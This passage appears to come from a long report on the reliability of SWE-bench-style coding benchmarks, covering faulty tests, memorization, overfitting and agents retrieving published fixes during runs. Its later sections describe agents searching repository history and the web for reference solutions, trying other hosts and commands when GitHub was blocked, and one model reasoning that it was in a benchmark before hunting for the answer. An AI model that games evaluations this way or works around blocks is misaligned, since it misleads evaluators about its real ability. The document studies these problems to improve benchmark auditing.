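Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks correctly. If the tests reject 24% of correct solutions and accept 8.5% of wrong ones, about 46 correct solutions and 3 wrong ones pass, and the reported score is 49%. If 24% and 8.5% are instead shares of all verdicts, nearly a third of the verdicts are wrong, and the score is 60 − 24 + 8.5, or 44.5%. Either way, Pro's tests would make this model look considerably worse than it is.

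Other evidence conflicts with these findings. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude, that found lenient tests more often than strict ones. Pro scores also fell sharply under the SWE-ABS team's stronger tests, which is hard to reconcile with a low rate of false accepts. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI's filter drew on records of failed attempts, which would help it find tests that were too strict. SWE-ABS looked only for wrong code among patches that had passed. Datacurve relied on a judge that could miss bugs, and missed bugs would make the tests look stricter and less lenient than they are.

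Datacurve also had a stake in the comparison, because the low error rates it reported, 1.1% false rejects and 0.3% false accepts, were for its own benchmark, DeepSWE. *TestJack* (2026), a study of methods for auditing coding benchmarks, found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 task descriptions don't mention some behaviour of the reference solution that most passing models also leave out. DeepSWE's tests accept those models' solutions, so the finding doesn't contradict the low rate of false rejects. But for about a quarter of the tasks, a judge may have no clear basis for calling a patch right or wrong.

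Pro's tests reject a substantial amount of correct code. Audits by engineers and by models both found many tasks with this fault, but the available evidence doesn't show whether Pro's scores are too high or too low overall.

### Why strict tests reward memory

False rejects lower some models' scores more than others. A model that has memorised the reference fix can reproduce the names and messages that the tests expect, so it is less likely to be wrongly rejected.

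The Verified task django-14725, for example, involves giving Django's formsets, which display several forms on one page, a way to let users edit existing records without adding new ones. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. A capable programmer might choose another name, such as `allow_new`, and fail the tests.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had used outside knowledge on this task. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and inferred that the code it was given might predate the change. It also included the point that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1. The model was using a remembered answer to the task, which a developer working on the original issue could not have looked up.

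GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on Verified, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. It's unclear how much of the rise came from memorization, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 31 tasks earlier models had solved. When OpenAI questioned models from three developers, each could reproduce details of some tasks or reference fixes, which is another sign of memorization.

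A model that passes such a test may have remembered the unstated detail, but Aggarwal and Hu note that it may also have guessed it or inferred it from the project's code. In their validation set, they found four tasks where the tests required an unstated choice, such as the order of a list, and nearly all the leading submissions still passed. Programmers and models often make the same conventional choice. The researchers suggest asking models for the missing details with and without access to the project, and comparing models released at different times. Success without the project's code would suggest that the model remembered the detail, especially if it is hard to guess.

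Memorization can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. Suppose 82 of Verified's 500 tasks require unstated details and the other 418 are sound. Model A solves 85% of the sound tasks and passes 10% of the others by guessing the missing details, for a total score of 72.7%. Model B solves only 80% of the sound tasks but has memorized enough to pass half of the others, and scores 75.1%.

Strict tests can have a similar effect during training. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-Gym, a collection of SWE-bench-style tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning. They had AI agents write alternative fixes that followed the issue, then checked whether the tests rejected them. In a sample of 512 tasks, they found tests that rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved, but in only 20% of those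 it sometimes solved. For one task, adding a sentence that stated the missing requirement raised the model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts.

Zhang and colleagues used a training method that compares several attempts at the same task and strengthens the behaviour behind the successful ones. If the tests reject every attempt, the model learns nothing from that task. If several attempts are correct but only one happens to use the name the tests require, training favours that one. About a fifth of the groups of attempts that the model could learn from came from tasks with this fault.

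The faulty tasks did moderate harm in this experiment. Models trained on a cleaned set of the same size and difficulty scored 2.4 points higher on tasks from Verified and 2.7 points higher on Pro. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, gave no such gain because it left in the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved.

On a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, the problem grows as models improve. In the example above, a model that solved all 418 sound tasks would score 83.6%. Any further points could come only from the 82 tasks with unstated requirements, where remembering the published fix, or finding it during the test, helps most.

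## Overfitting to a fixed public benchmark

OpenAI's engineers judged 82 of Verified's 500 tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass. By September 2026, the best models were passing most of those 82. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results page from the benchmarking company Vals AI, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.00%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.20%. At 97%, Claude failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82.

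Some of those passes may be lucky guesses, but they could also come from training that taught the models about these particular tasks. Benchmark overfitting is improvement on one benchmark's tasks that doesn't carry over to new tasks of the same kind. It can arise in training, in choosing between versions of a model, or in designing the harness, even if nobody cheats.

### Training on the problems or their solutions

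AI developers train models on public GitHub pages, so contamination can happen by accident. Its extent varies between models. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and Mamede, 2024) found strong signs that an older model, codegen-multi, had memorized Defects4J, but only limited signs in Llama 3.1, which was trained on more data.

OpenAI's February 2026 article describes an automated search for memorized tasks. For each task in Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, reference fix and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 could change the tested model's instructions, try different questions, write the opening words of the reply and adapt to earlier answers. After each turn, a judge model recorded how much new information about the task the reply contained and rated the contamination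 from "none" to "strong". GPT-5's questions might have revealed the answers, so another judge checked the strong cases for this. OpenAI's researchers then read the examples they published.

GPT-5.2 received the ID of a Django task and part of its description, which said that the login code shouldn't query the database when the username is `None`. It named the right file and function and added two lines, starting with `if username is None or password is None`. The human fix adds the same two lines. The excerpt didn't mention the password, so the password check probably came from memory.

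OpenAI calls GPT-5.2's recalled patch the exact reference fix, but GPT-5.2 put the check three lines higher than the human programmer did. There, the check runs before Django looks for a login name under another label, such as `email`, so the patch would break logins on sites that supply an email address instead of a username.

When asked about an astropy task, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it word for word. Those lines were in the old code, which a model can read in the repository during the benchmark, and the human fix deleted them. This shows that Claude had memorized a passage of astropy, but it is weak evidence that Claude had memorized the fix.

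The result for Gemini 3 Flash Preview is harder to explain away. Given only the ID of another Django task, the model described the bug, which allowed usernames to end with a line break. It also wrote out the corrected pattern in both places where the human fix changed it and gave the correct line numbers.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

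Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, looked for signs that models had already seen the Verified tasks. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without showing it any code, and noted when its answers contained details they hadn't yet revealed. For every model tested this way, more than 65% of the tasks showed some sign of leakage, and for more than 18% the model recalled part of the patch or the tests. The larger figure includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows Django well could often do without having seen the fix.

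### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) compared SWE-bench Verified with similar tasks to try to separate memory of its tasks from general knowledge. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models an issue's text and the project's name, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer was correct if it matched a file in the human fix.

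In a second experiment, the models saw the issue and the affected file, but the researchers had removed the functions that the human fix changed. The models had to write those functions knowing little more about them than their names. The researchers then measured how many five-token sequences (a token is a word or part of a word) in the models' functions also appeared in the human version.

| Source of the tasks | Right file, o3 | Right file, average of ten models | Text overlap, Claude 4 Opus |
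|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% | 34.9% |
| Rest of the original SWE-bench | 69% | 64% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular projects | 55% | 50% | 13.9% |

The file percentages come from the paper's chart, which shows a high of 56% for the other projects, although the abstract says 53%.

Some issues mention the file that needs changing. When Liang and colleagues removed issues containing file paths or import statements, o3 still scored 70% on Verified and 47% on the other projects.

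They conclude that the models had memorized particular tasks and were also biased towards the 12 SWE-bench projects. Their file-naming results support the first conclusion better than the second. On average, the models did no better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from other popular projects, so familiarity with Django or SymPy can't explain why they scored higher on the older tasks. The older tasks might be partly easier because the programmers who screened SWE-bench Verified removed vague issues, and a clear issue makes the faulty file easier to guess. But the models also scored much higher on the unscreened SWE-bench tasks than on the newer ones.

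Liang and colleagues also gave eight models the code just before each section that the human fix changed, but not the issue, and asked them to continue it. Each model reproduced at least one changed section exactly in between 11.7% and 31.6% of Verified tasks, and Claude 4 Opus had the highest rate. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't repeat the experiment on new tasks. Some changed sections may be so short or conventional that a good programmer would write the same thing without seeing the fix.

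### How much remembering adds to a score

A model that reproduces an unusual fix exactly has almost certainly seen it in training, but it might have solved the task without that memory. Even a model that can't reproduce the fix may remember which file to open. To measure how much memorisation affects the score, evaluators need to give the model the same task in a form it doesn't recognise.

Chen and colleagues did this by disguising the repositories. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered the functions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. Software restored the original names in the model's commands, and the usual tests graded the patch.

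With everything disguised, GPT-5.4-mini's score on Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell 14.4 points, but its test covered only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Rewording the issue made little difference, while renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points.

The models also took more actions when the names were disguised. On one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the disguised ones, although it submitted the same patch both times. Across the benchmark, exploring the code accounted for more than 80% of the extra actions.

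The disguise might make any task harder, so Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. This check is useful but weak, because a loss proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could have hidden.

Disguising the code also makes ordinary knowledge of the projects less useful. A programmer who had used Django for years would be slower if someone renamed everything in it, and nobody would call that programmer's experience contamination. The drop of 6 to 11 points on the full benchmark therefore reflects the loss of both this knowledge and memory of the tasks. The three models still kept 76% to 92% of their original scores, so most of what they could do on Verified didn't depend on recognising the code. None of them was among the models that later scored above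 96%.

Another approach is to check submitted patches for signs of memorization. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the April 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes an auditor that does this. The auditor, itself a Claude model, compares each patch with the reference fix and estimates the probability that the tested model had memorized the fix. Identical code or a distinctive comment raises the estimate, but the auditor discounts similarities that any competent solution would have. This could catch a copied fix, but it would probably miss a model that remembered what the tests require and wrote its own code to satisfy them.

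### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer can overfit to a benchmark without training on it. If a team tries 20 versions of a system, with different prompts or training settings, and publishes the highest score, some of that score will be luck.

If every version has an 80% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

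If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of 20 equally good versions will score on average 1.87 standard errors, or 3.3 points, above the true rate. The team would then publish a score of about 83.3% for a system that really solves 80%.

In practice the effect is usually smaller, because all 20 versions attempt the same tasks. The standard deviation of 1.8 points includes chance differences in which tasks were chosen for the benchmark. An easy set of tasks raises every version's score, so it doesn't help one version beat another. Suppose every version always solves the same 375 tasks, never solves another 75, and has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 50. The expected score is still 80%, but only the results on those 50 tasks can vary. The standard deviation between versions falls to 0.7 points, and the best of the 20 scores would be about 1.3 points too high.

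The simple formula can overstate how much a model's score varies between runs. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) ran several models five times each on Verified. Their figures imply that DeepSeek-V3-0324, which averaged 39.7%, had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points between runs, while the formula gives 2.2. For Llama 4 Maverick, the standard deviation was about 1.8 points, close to the formula's prediction.

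Running the winning version again removes this kind of luck, but it doesn't help if the version happens to suit these 500 tasks better than others. For example, a prompt that encourages small edits might do well because Verified contains many small bugs. Its advantage would appear every time the team ran the benchmark but shrink on a different set of tasks.

The three leading models on Vals AI's page solved 485, 482 and 481 tasks, so an advantage of a point or two is enough to change the order at the top.

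### Evidence from image recognition and Kaggle

Researchers worried about reusing test sets long before coding benchmarks existed. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data and decides the final ranking on another part that stays private. In a contest to detect the Higgs boson, a team led by the physicist Luboš Motl ranked first on the public part and eighth on the private part. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score.

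That case seems unusual. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied many Kaggle contests in 2019 and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025).

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had been using to compare image-recognition models for about a decade. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, but accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, which they attributed to slightly harder images. Models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If most of the progress had come from years of choosing models by their scores on the old images,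 the later models should have lost more of their advantage on the new ones.

*The Ladder*, a 2015 paper by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, offers one explanation for why reusing a benchmark can be fairly harmless. It proposes a leaderboard that reveals a new score only when it is clearly better than the entrant's previous best, which stops people from chasing tiny random improvements. The paper adds that researchers who choose to ignore small differences get much the same protection from an ordinary leaderboard.

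This evidence should apply to a team that looks only at total scores. A single percentage contains very little information about how to fix any of the 500 bugs, so choosing between versions by score can't put the answers into a model.

The evidence on overfitting from ImageNet and Kaggle doesn't carry over well to models trained on web-scale data. The ImageNet models learned from a separate set of training images, while a language model's training data may include a SWE-bench issue, its fix and a discussion of both. Developers can also read every SWE-bench Verified task that their model failed, along with the human fix and the tests, and then collect training data that addresses those failures. Kaggle's entrants couldn't do this with the private data that decided their contests.

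### Harnesses built around the tasks

Harnesses can overfit too. Badertdinov and colleagues note that developers often build and adjust them on parts of SWE-bench itself. A developer who sees an agent struggle to run Django's tests might add the right command to its instructions, which would help with any work on Django but not with projects outside the benchmark. Because the benchmark has only 12 projects, and Django alone supplies nearly half of the tasks in Verified, a few such additions can affect many tasks.

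In the extreme case, the harness contains the answers. Agents often read a file of general instructions before they start work. A developer could add notes on individual tasks to that file, or have the harness supply them when it recognises a task's ID, so that the model only has to copy the solution. Detecting this requires the harness's code or the full trajectory, but Badertdinov and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries use closed-source harnesses and that the teams run the benchmark themselves.

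They also describe less blatant ways for a harness to raise a score. It may let the model make several attempts and pick one, use information from the final tests, or report pass@N as if it were pass@1. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, reporting pass@5 as pass@1 would have raised the score on Verified from 39.7% to 57.4%.

### Scores on new tasks

If overfitting is inflating a model's scores, those scores should fall on tasks created after its training. Some benchmarks therefore keep adding new tasks. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) adds short algorithmic problems, and its first results showed signs of contamination and possible overfitting to HumanEval. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench add recent GitHub issues.

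Scores on these issues are much lower than on Verified. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness with the same settings on both benchmarks. The model solved 43.20% of the Verified tasks and 19.25% of the 1,319 newer ones.

Memorization may account for only part of that gap. People had screened Verified for unclear issues and bad tests, while software collected the new tasks automatically. The new tasks also include some large repairs. The agent solved 48% of the new tasks whose human fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but fewer than 10% of those whose fix changed more than 100 lines.

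Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents may have overfitted to the SWE-bench projects, because Claude solved 22.96% of the new tasks from those projects and 18.89% of the rest. With only 216 tasks in the first group, the four-point difference could be chance. They also found no clear trend by date among issues from early 2024 to early 2025. If being on GitHub before training made an issue much easier, agents should have solved the older ones more often. Exposure could still have made SWE-bench Verified's tasks easier, since people have copied and discussed them far more than ordinary GitHub issues.

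Comparing several models avoids some of these problems, because harder tasks should lower all their scores. Badertdinov and colleagues tested two versions of DeepSeek-V3 on Verified and on issues from March and April 2025. The later version scored 39.7% on Verified and the earlier one 35.2%, but they were almost level on the new issues, at 21.3% and 21.9%. Overfitting to Verified would produce this pattern. However, the later version was 2.6 points ahead on issues from January 2025, so some of its improvement may have been real.

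The 2026 results show a similar pattern. Steel.dev, a website that compiles benchmark results, lists four models within a point of each other on Verified, using scores reported mostly by the developers themselves. SWE-rebench (2026) ran the same models on 57 issues from February 2026.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New issues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 62.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 54.6% |
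| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 60.7% |

All four scored at least 15 points lower on the new issues, and MiniMax M2.5 lost about 26. Its results suggest more overfitting than the others', but the gap between it and GPT-5.2 is about six tasks. The developers may also have used more favourable harnesses and settings for their own scores.

Such choices can have a large effect. In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of SWE-rebench's 48 new tasks (AI-Radar, 2026). In February it solved 65.3%. Between the two rounds, SWE-rebench had removed its limit of 80 steps per task and the worked demonstrations in its prompt. For some tasks, it had also started telling models the names of functions that the tests call. The February tasks were also new. The model's 13.6-point gain was almost as large as GPT-5.2's drop between Verified and the February issues.

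The fall on new tasks is therefore too large and consistent to ignore, but it doesn't measure how many points a model gained from memorization. The small monthly samples add to the uncertainty. At a pass rate of 60%, a score on 57 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points. According to AI-Radar, SWE-rebench has since moved to larger batches, starting with 110 tasks from March to May 2026. At the same pass rate, a batch of that size reduces the error to about 4.7 points.

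## Finding the published fix while the benchmark runs

A model can copy the solution to a task even if it never saw that task in training. Coding agents can read files, run programs and often use the internet. Tasks in the SWE-bench family come from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public. If an agent can reach the published fix during the task, the benchmark has run-time leakage. Contamination happens in training and is hard to prove, but an agent that looks up a fix usually leaves a record in the trajectory.

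### Where an agent can find the fix

The nearest copy of the fix is often in the repository itself. Most projects track their code with a program called Git, which stores each saved version as a "commit". To prepare a task, a benchmark designer usually downloads the project with its complete history and then sets the files back to the base commit. Git still has the later commits, including the one with the human fix. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that deleting the branch names that lead to those commits isn't enough, because Git keeps the commits until a separate cleanup removes them.

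An agent can often find the right commit by searching for a word from the bug report. Some task descriptions give the number of the pull request. According to *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), agents could use those numbers to find reference fixes in SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The code that built the test environments had removed later history from the Python projects but not from the others.

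Even if the repository's history is clean, the fix is still on GitHub, where anyone can read the pull request. Every later release of the software also includes the fix, so an agent can download one and read the repaired code. Other websites keep copies of the pull request and the releases.

Software left on the test machine can also lead an agent to look for a published fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. In another run, an agent found a web page that displayed a SWE-bench task's hidden tests and reference fix.

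Private code can leak in the same way. Superconductor, a company that sells a workspace for coding agents, built a benchmark from ten pull requests in its own codebase. Rajendhran reports in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* that agents retrieved the original solution in 49 of 339 runs. They reused it directly in 32 and relied on it without copying it in the other 17. The agents could read these private solutions because they had the company's repository and, in some cases, its GitHub access.

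### From a bug report to a suspicious weekend

The problem became widely known in 2025, when Jacob Kahn reported on SWE-bench's GitHub page that agents could access later versions of the projects they were repairing. In one run, a model working on the testing tool pytest found the later fix, wrote that the bug "was already identified and fixed in later versions", and applied the same change.

SWE-bench's maintainers had written code to hide the later history and believed it worked. They said only recent models had exploited the gap, and only in a tiny fraction of runs. They based that estimate on a quick preliminary search, because nobody yet had an automatic way to check old trajectories. The maintainers then removed the later history from the test environments and did more cleanup in early 2026.

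Their repair didn't reach copies that people had already downloaded. IQuestLab initially claimed that its IQuest-Coder-V1 model solved 81.4% of SWE-bench Verified. According to AICybr's review, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, it had used outdated environments in which the model could read future commits. When IQuestLab repeated the evaluation in the official environment, the score was 76.2%. That is 26 fewer tasks, although ordinary variation between runs could account for a few of them.

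Poolside, a company that trains coding models, had the same problem during training. One of its reinforcement learning runs gained about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend and reached roughly 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) reports that the team was suspicious because no other benchmark showed the jump. The test environments still contained the repositories' later history, and the agent had been searching it for the reference fix.

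Poolside removed that history, then found agents trying to download the projects from GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the benchmark's own software needed it to install other programs. Even with GitHub blocked, agents looked in web archives, package registries and Bitbucket, another code host. Many of these attempts failed. When the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's models, blocked certain GitHub actions, agents also tried other commands to get around the block, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a report by the AI safety research institute MIRI.

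### How often agents retrieve fixes, and what it adds

Jain's June 2026 article reports a study by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. An auditor model read 731 trajectories in which Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, attempted SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor could see the task and the trajectory but not whether the patch had passed. It judged that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions.

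In 57% of all trajectories, the model found the merged pull request or the repaired file online and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history. Cursor had downloaded its test environments before SWE-bench's maintainers repaired theirs. Jain doesn't report how often human reviewers agreed with the auditor.

Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history removed and internet access limited to a list of package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

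Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a coding model, Composer 2.5, that competes with Claude, and it promotes a private benchmark as an alternative to public ones. But Composer's score fell more than any other model's in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Jain writes that Cursor doesn't consider its standard SWE-Bench Pro score reliable.

Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve fixes far more often than older ones, although the GPT models in the study generally had smaller gaps. Other experiments make the trend less clear. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares 13 models on SWE-Bench Pro with and without the later history, with the internet off both times. Without the history, Opus 4.6 fell almost seven points, from 57.45% to 50.58%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost between three and four points, and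 the other ten models moved by about a point or less.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* reports that removing the later history lowered scores on SWE-bench Multilingual by 8.0 points for Opus 4.7, 5.0 for Kimi 2.6 and 2.0 for Qwen 3.6-flash. In Cursor's study, Opus 4.7 lost only 1.6 to 5.1 points on the same benchmark, depending on its effort setting, even though Cursor also restricted internet access.

Differences in instructions could explain much of this. Cursor saw more attempts to retrieve fixes when it told the model to keep working without stopping. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* also tested four Qwen models with an added instruction to read a file's history before editing it and to search the repository's history for anything named in the task. The added instruction is sensible advice for a programmer and doesn't mention copying a fix. Qwen3.6 27B scored 49.7% without the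 later history. With it, the model scored 51.4% under the normal instructions and 66.8% with the addition, so the small change in wording increased the leak's effect from about two points to 17.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* is a repaired version of Pro by Pujun Zheng and colleagues. Dan and colleagues report that when Zheng's team blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Some results change by chance when a model repeats a benchmark, but chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction. The net loss of 171 passes would be about 23 percentage points on Pro's 731 public tasks.

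### Why scores fall less than retrieval rates suggest

Opus 4.8 retrieved 63% of its successful solutions, but its score fell by only 14.1 points once it could no longer do so, because a model may look up a fix that it could have written itself.

Let g be the share of all tasks that a model solves with a retrieved fix, and let u be the share of those tasks that it could also solve without one. If blocking retrieval changes nothing else, then

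points lost = 100 × g(1 − u)

For Opus 4.8, g is 63% of 87.1%, or about 0.55. A loss of 14.1 points means u is about 0.74, so the model could probably have solved around three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it looked up.

Scale AI and Reflection AI checked this more directly while preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2. They found that an unnamed leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of them (68%). The other 114 would account for 15.6 points on the full benchmark.

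Open models show a similar pattern. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on SWE-bench Multilingual with the later history removed, first with internet access and then without. Three judge models read each trajectory and voted on whether the agent had used a shortcut, such as downloading the fix or writing it from memory.

| Model | Tasks solved with a shortcut, internet on | Score, internet on | Score, internet off | Implied u |
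|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.7% | 80.6% | 71.2% | 0.74 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 63.9% | 87.7% | 75.1% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 72.1% | 89.6% | 76.9% | 0.82 |

The last column applies the formula above to the team's figures. It may overstate what the models could do unaided, because a model can still recall code it has memorized when the internet is off. With the internet off, the judges still found that models had passed the tests with help from shortcuts in between 15% and 26% of all runs. Most of these shortcuts were probably recalled code, since the team had blocked the other main shortcuts.

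Another experiment by the team suggests that the models didn't need those shortcuts either. Ludwig and colleagues told the agents to write their own solutions, without using upstream code, future commits or remembered fixes. With this instruction and no internet access, the judges attributed success to shortcuts in only 3% to 7% of runs. The scores were 73.1%, 75.0% and 79.0%, about the same as before or slightly higher. The judges may still have missed some help from memory.

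The drop under isolation is an imperfect measure of how much retrieving published fixes had raised the score. An agent without internet access may also score lower because it loses documentation and the source code of other programs, which a working programmer would consult. The drop could instead understate the effect of retrieval, because Cursor's isolated agents could still reach package registries, which may hold newer releases containing the fix.

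Looking up published fixes can now add little to the strongest models' scores. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 with internet access blocked except for the connection to the model itself, although it may have seen some of the fixes in training. When Dan and colleagues left the internet open, 32 of its 642 runs (5%) contacted a code host, and 25 of those downloaded the project that the agent was repairing. The 5% rate is far below the one Cursor found for Opus 4.8, though the harnesses and tasks differed.

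### Searching when there is nothing to find

An agent may also search for a published fix when none exists. Ludwig and colleagues tested the same three models on DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks rather than ones taken from existing pull requests. With internet access, the agents attempted a shortcut in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs but succeeded in 6.2% to 17.4%.

In November 2026, Gui published an experiment designed to prevent models from finding published fixes. Its 20 tasks were not in the public benchmarks and came from three large projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler toolkit LLVM. Gui removed every future commit, blocked the internet and installed few other programs. Each of nine models attempted every task three times in the same harness. The models could read the code and propose a solution but not change any files.

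Gui sorted suspicious actions into three levels. The lowest level was looking for commits made after the base commit, which included trying to reach the project's website. The middle level was searching Git's internal storage for deleted commits. The most serious level was searching the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 searched. Its only flagged action was checking installed packages during a task about a broken build. Gui considers this ordinary engineering, since anyone repairing a build has to know what is installed.

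The other eight models varied widely. Leaving out the build task, the experiment had nine tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM:

| Model | Tasks with a marked search, out of nine |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 |
| MiMo v2.6 Flash | 3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 |

A task counts here if the model made a marked search in any of its three attempts, so the table doesn't show how often each model searched.

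Some of the searches were clearly attempts to find the answer. While working on a Linux bug, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark, where the fix commit "may or may not be present". It searched Git's storage, tried to reach the kernel's website and looked for another copy of the source on the machine. On an FFmpeg task, GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it. When the download failed, it worked out a solution from the code.

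More models tended to search on harder tasks. No model searched on two of the simplest, which were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file type to a list. Gui measured difficulty by how much results varied between attempts. This is only a rough guide, because a task that every model fails would also show little variation.

Gui argues that the models learned to search in training environments that leaked the answers. The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't confirm it, because Gui didn't compare models trained with and without such leaks. The models also couldn't edit code or test a fix, which may have encouraged them to look elsewhere for help. Gui didn't test any GPT or Qwen models.

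Deciding whether a search is cheating also requires guessing its purpose. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was flagged on one LLVM task only because it listed the machine's installed source code and libraries. Gui puts this in the most serious category, but a programmer might do it to see what was available. If the model's reasoning mentioned looking for the answer, that would be strong evidence of cheating, but the command alone isn't.

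Cursor found that Opus 4.8 frequently retrieved fixes, which is hard to reconcile with Gui's result for the same model. Gui takes that result as evidence that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Opus 4.8 may search less when internet access is blocked, or Gui's instructions may have discouraged searching. A model that doesn't retrieve fixes in one harness may still do so in another.

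### Where research ends

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent repairing bluemonday, a program that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug description suggested that an earlier version had worked correctly, so the agent searched the project's history and found the original fix. The paper calls this "a perfectly reasonable strategy" and blames the benchmark for including the answer.

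Finding an existing fix is usually better than writing a new one at work, but in a benchmark it changes what the score measures. An agent's skill at finding published patches doesn't help a customer whose bug nobody has fixed yet. One reasonable rule is to allow only information that a programmer could have found when the issue was first reported. This would allow old commits, documentation and similar programs, but not the project's later fix.

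A case from Poolside is harder to judge. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, includes one on path tracing, a method of drawing realistic images by simulating light. The agent searched for similar problems and found smallpt, a short path-tracing program, on its author's website. Smallpt had inspired the task, but the task wasn't a direct copy. Adams and colleagues write that recognising a new problem as a version of a solved one is an important engineering skill, so they wouldn't dismiss the search as cheating.

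They also describe a run by GPT-5.4 on another Terminal-Bench task, which asked for the moves played in a video of the text adventure *Zork*. The model searched a speedrunning website for a list of those moves. Unlike smallpt, which was a solution to a similar problem, the list would have been the whole answer.

Researchers disagree about what counts as cheating. Ludwig and colleagues count it as a shortcut when a model writes code from its memory of the published fix. Gui treats the same behaviour as honest, because the model already had that knowledge when the task began. Gui also accepts it when agents come across future commits while browsing a project's full history with routine commands, as long as they weren't looking for them. Two audits of the same trajectories could therefore produce quite different rates of cheating.

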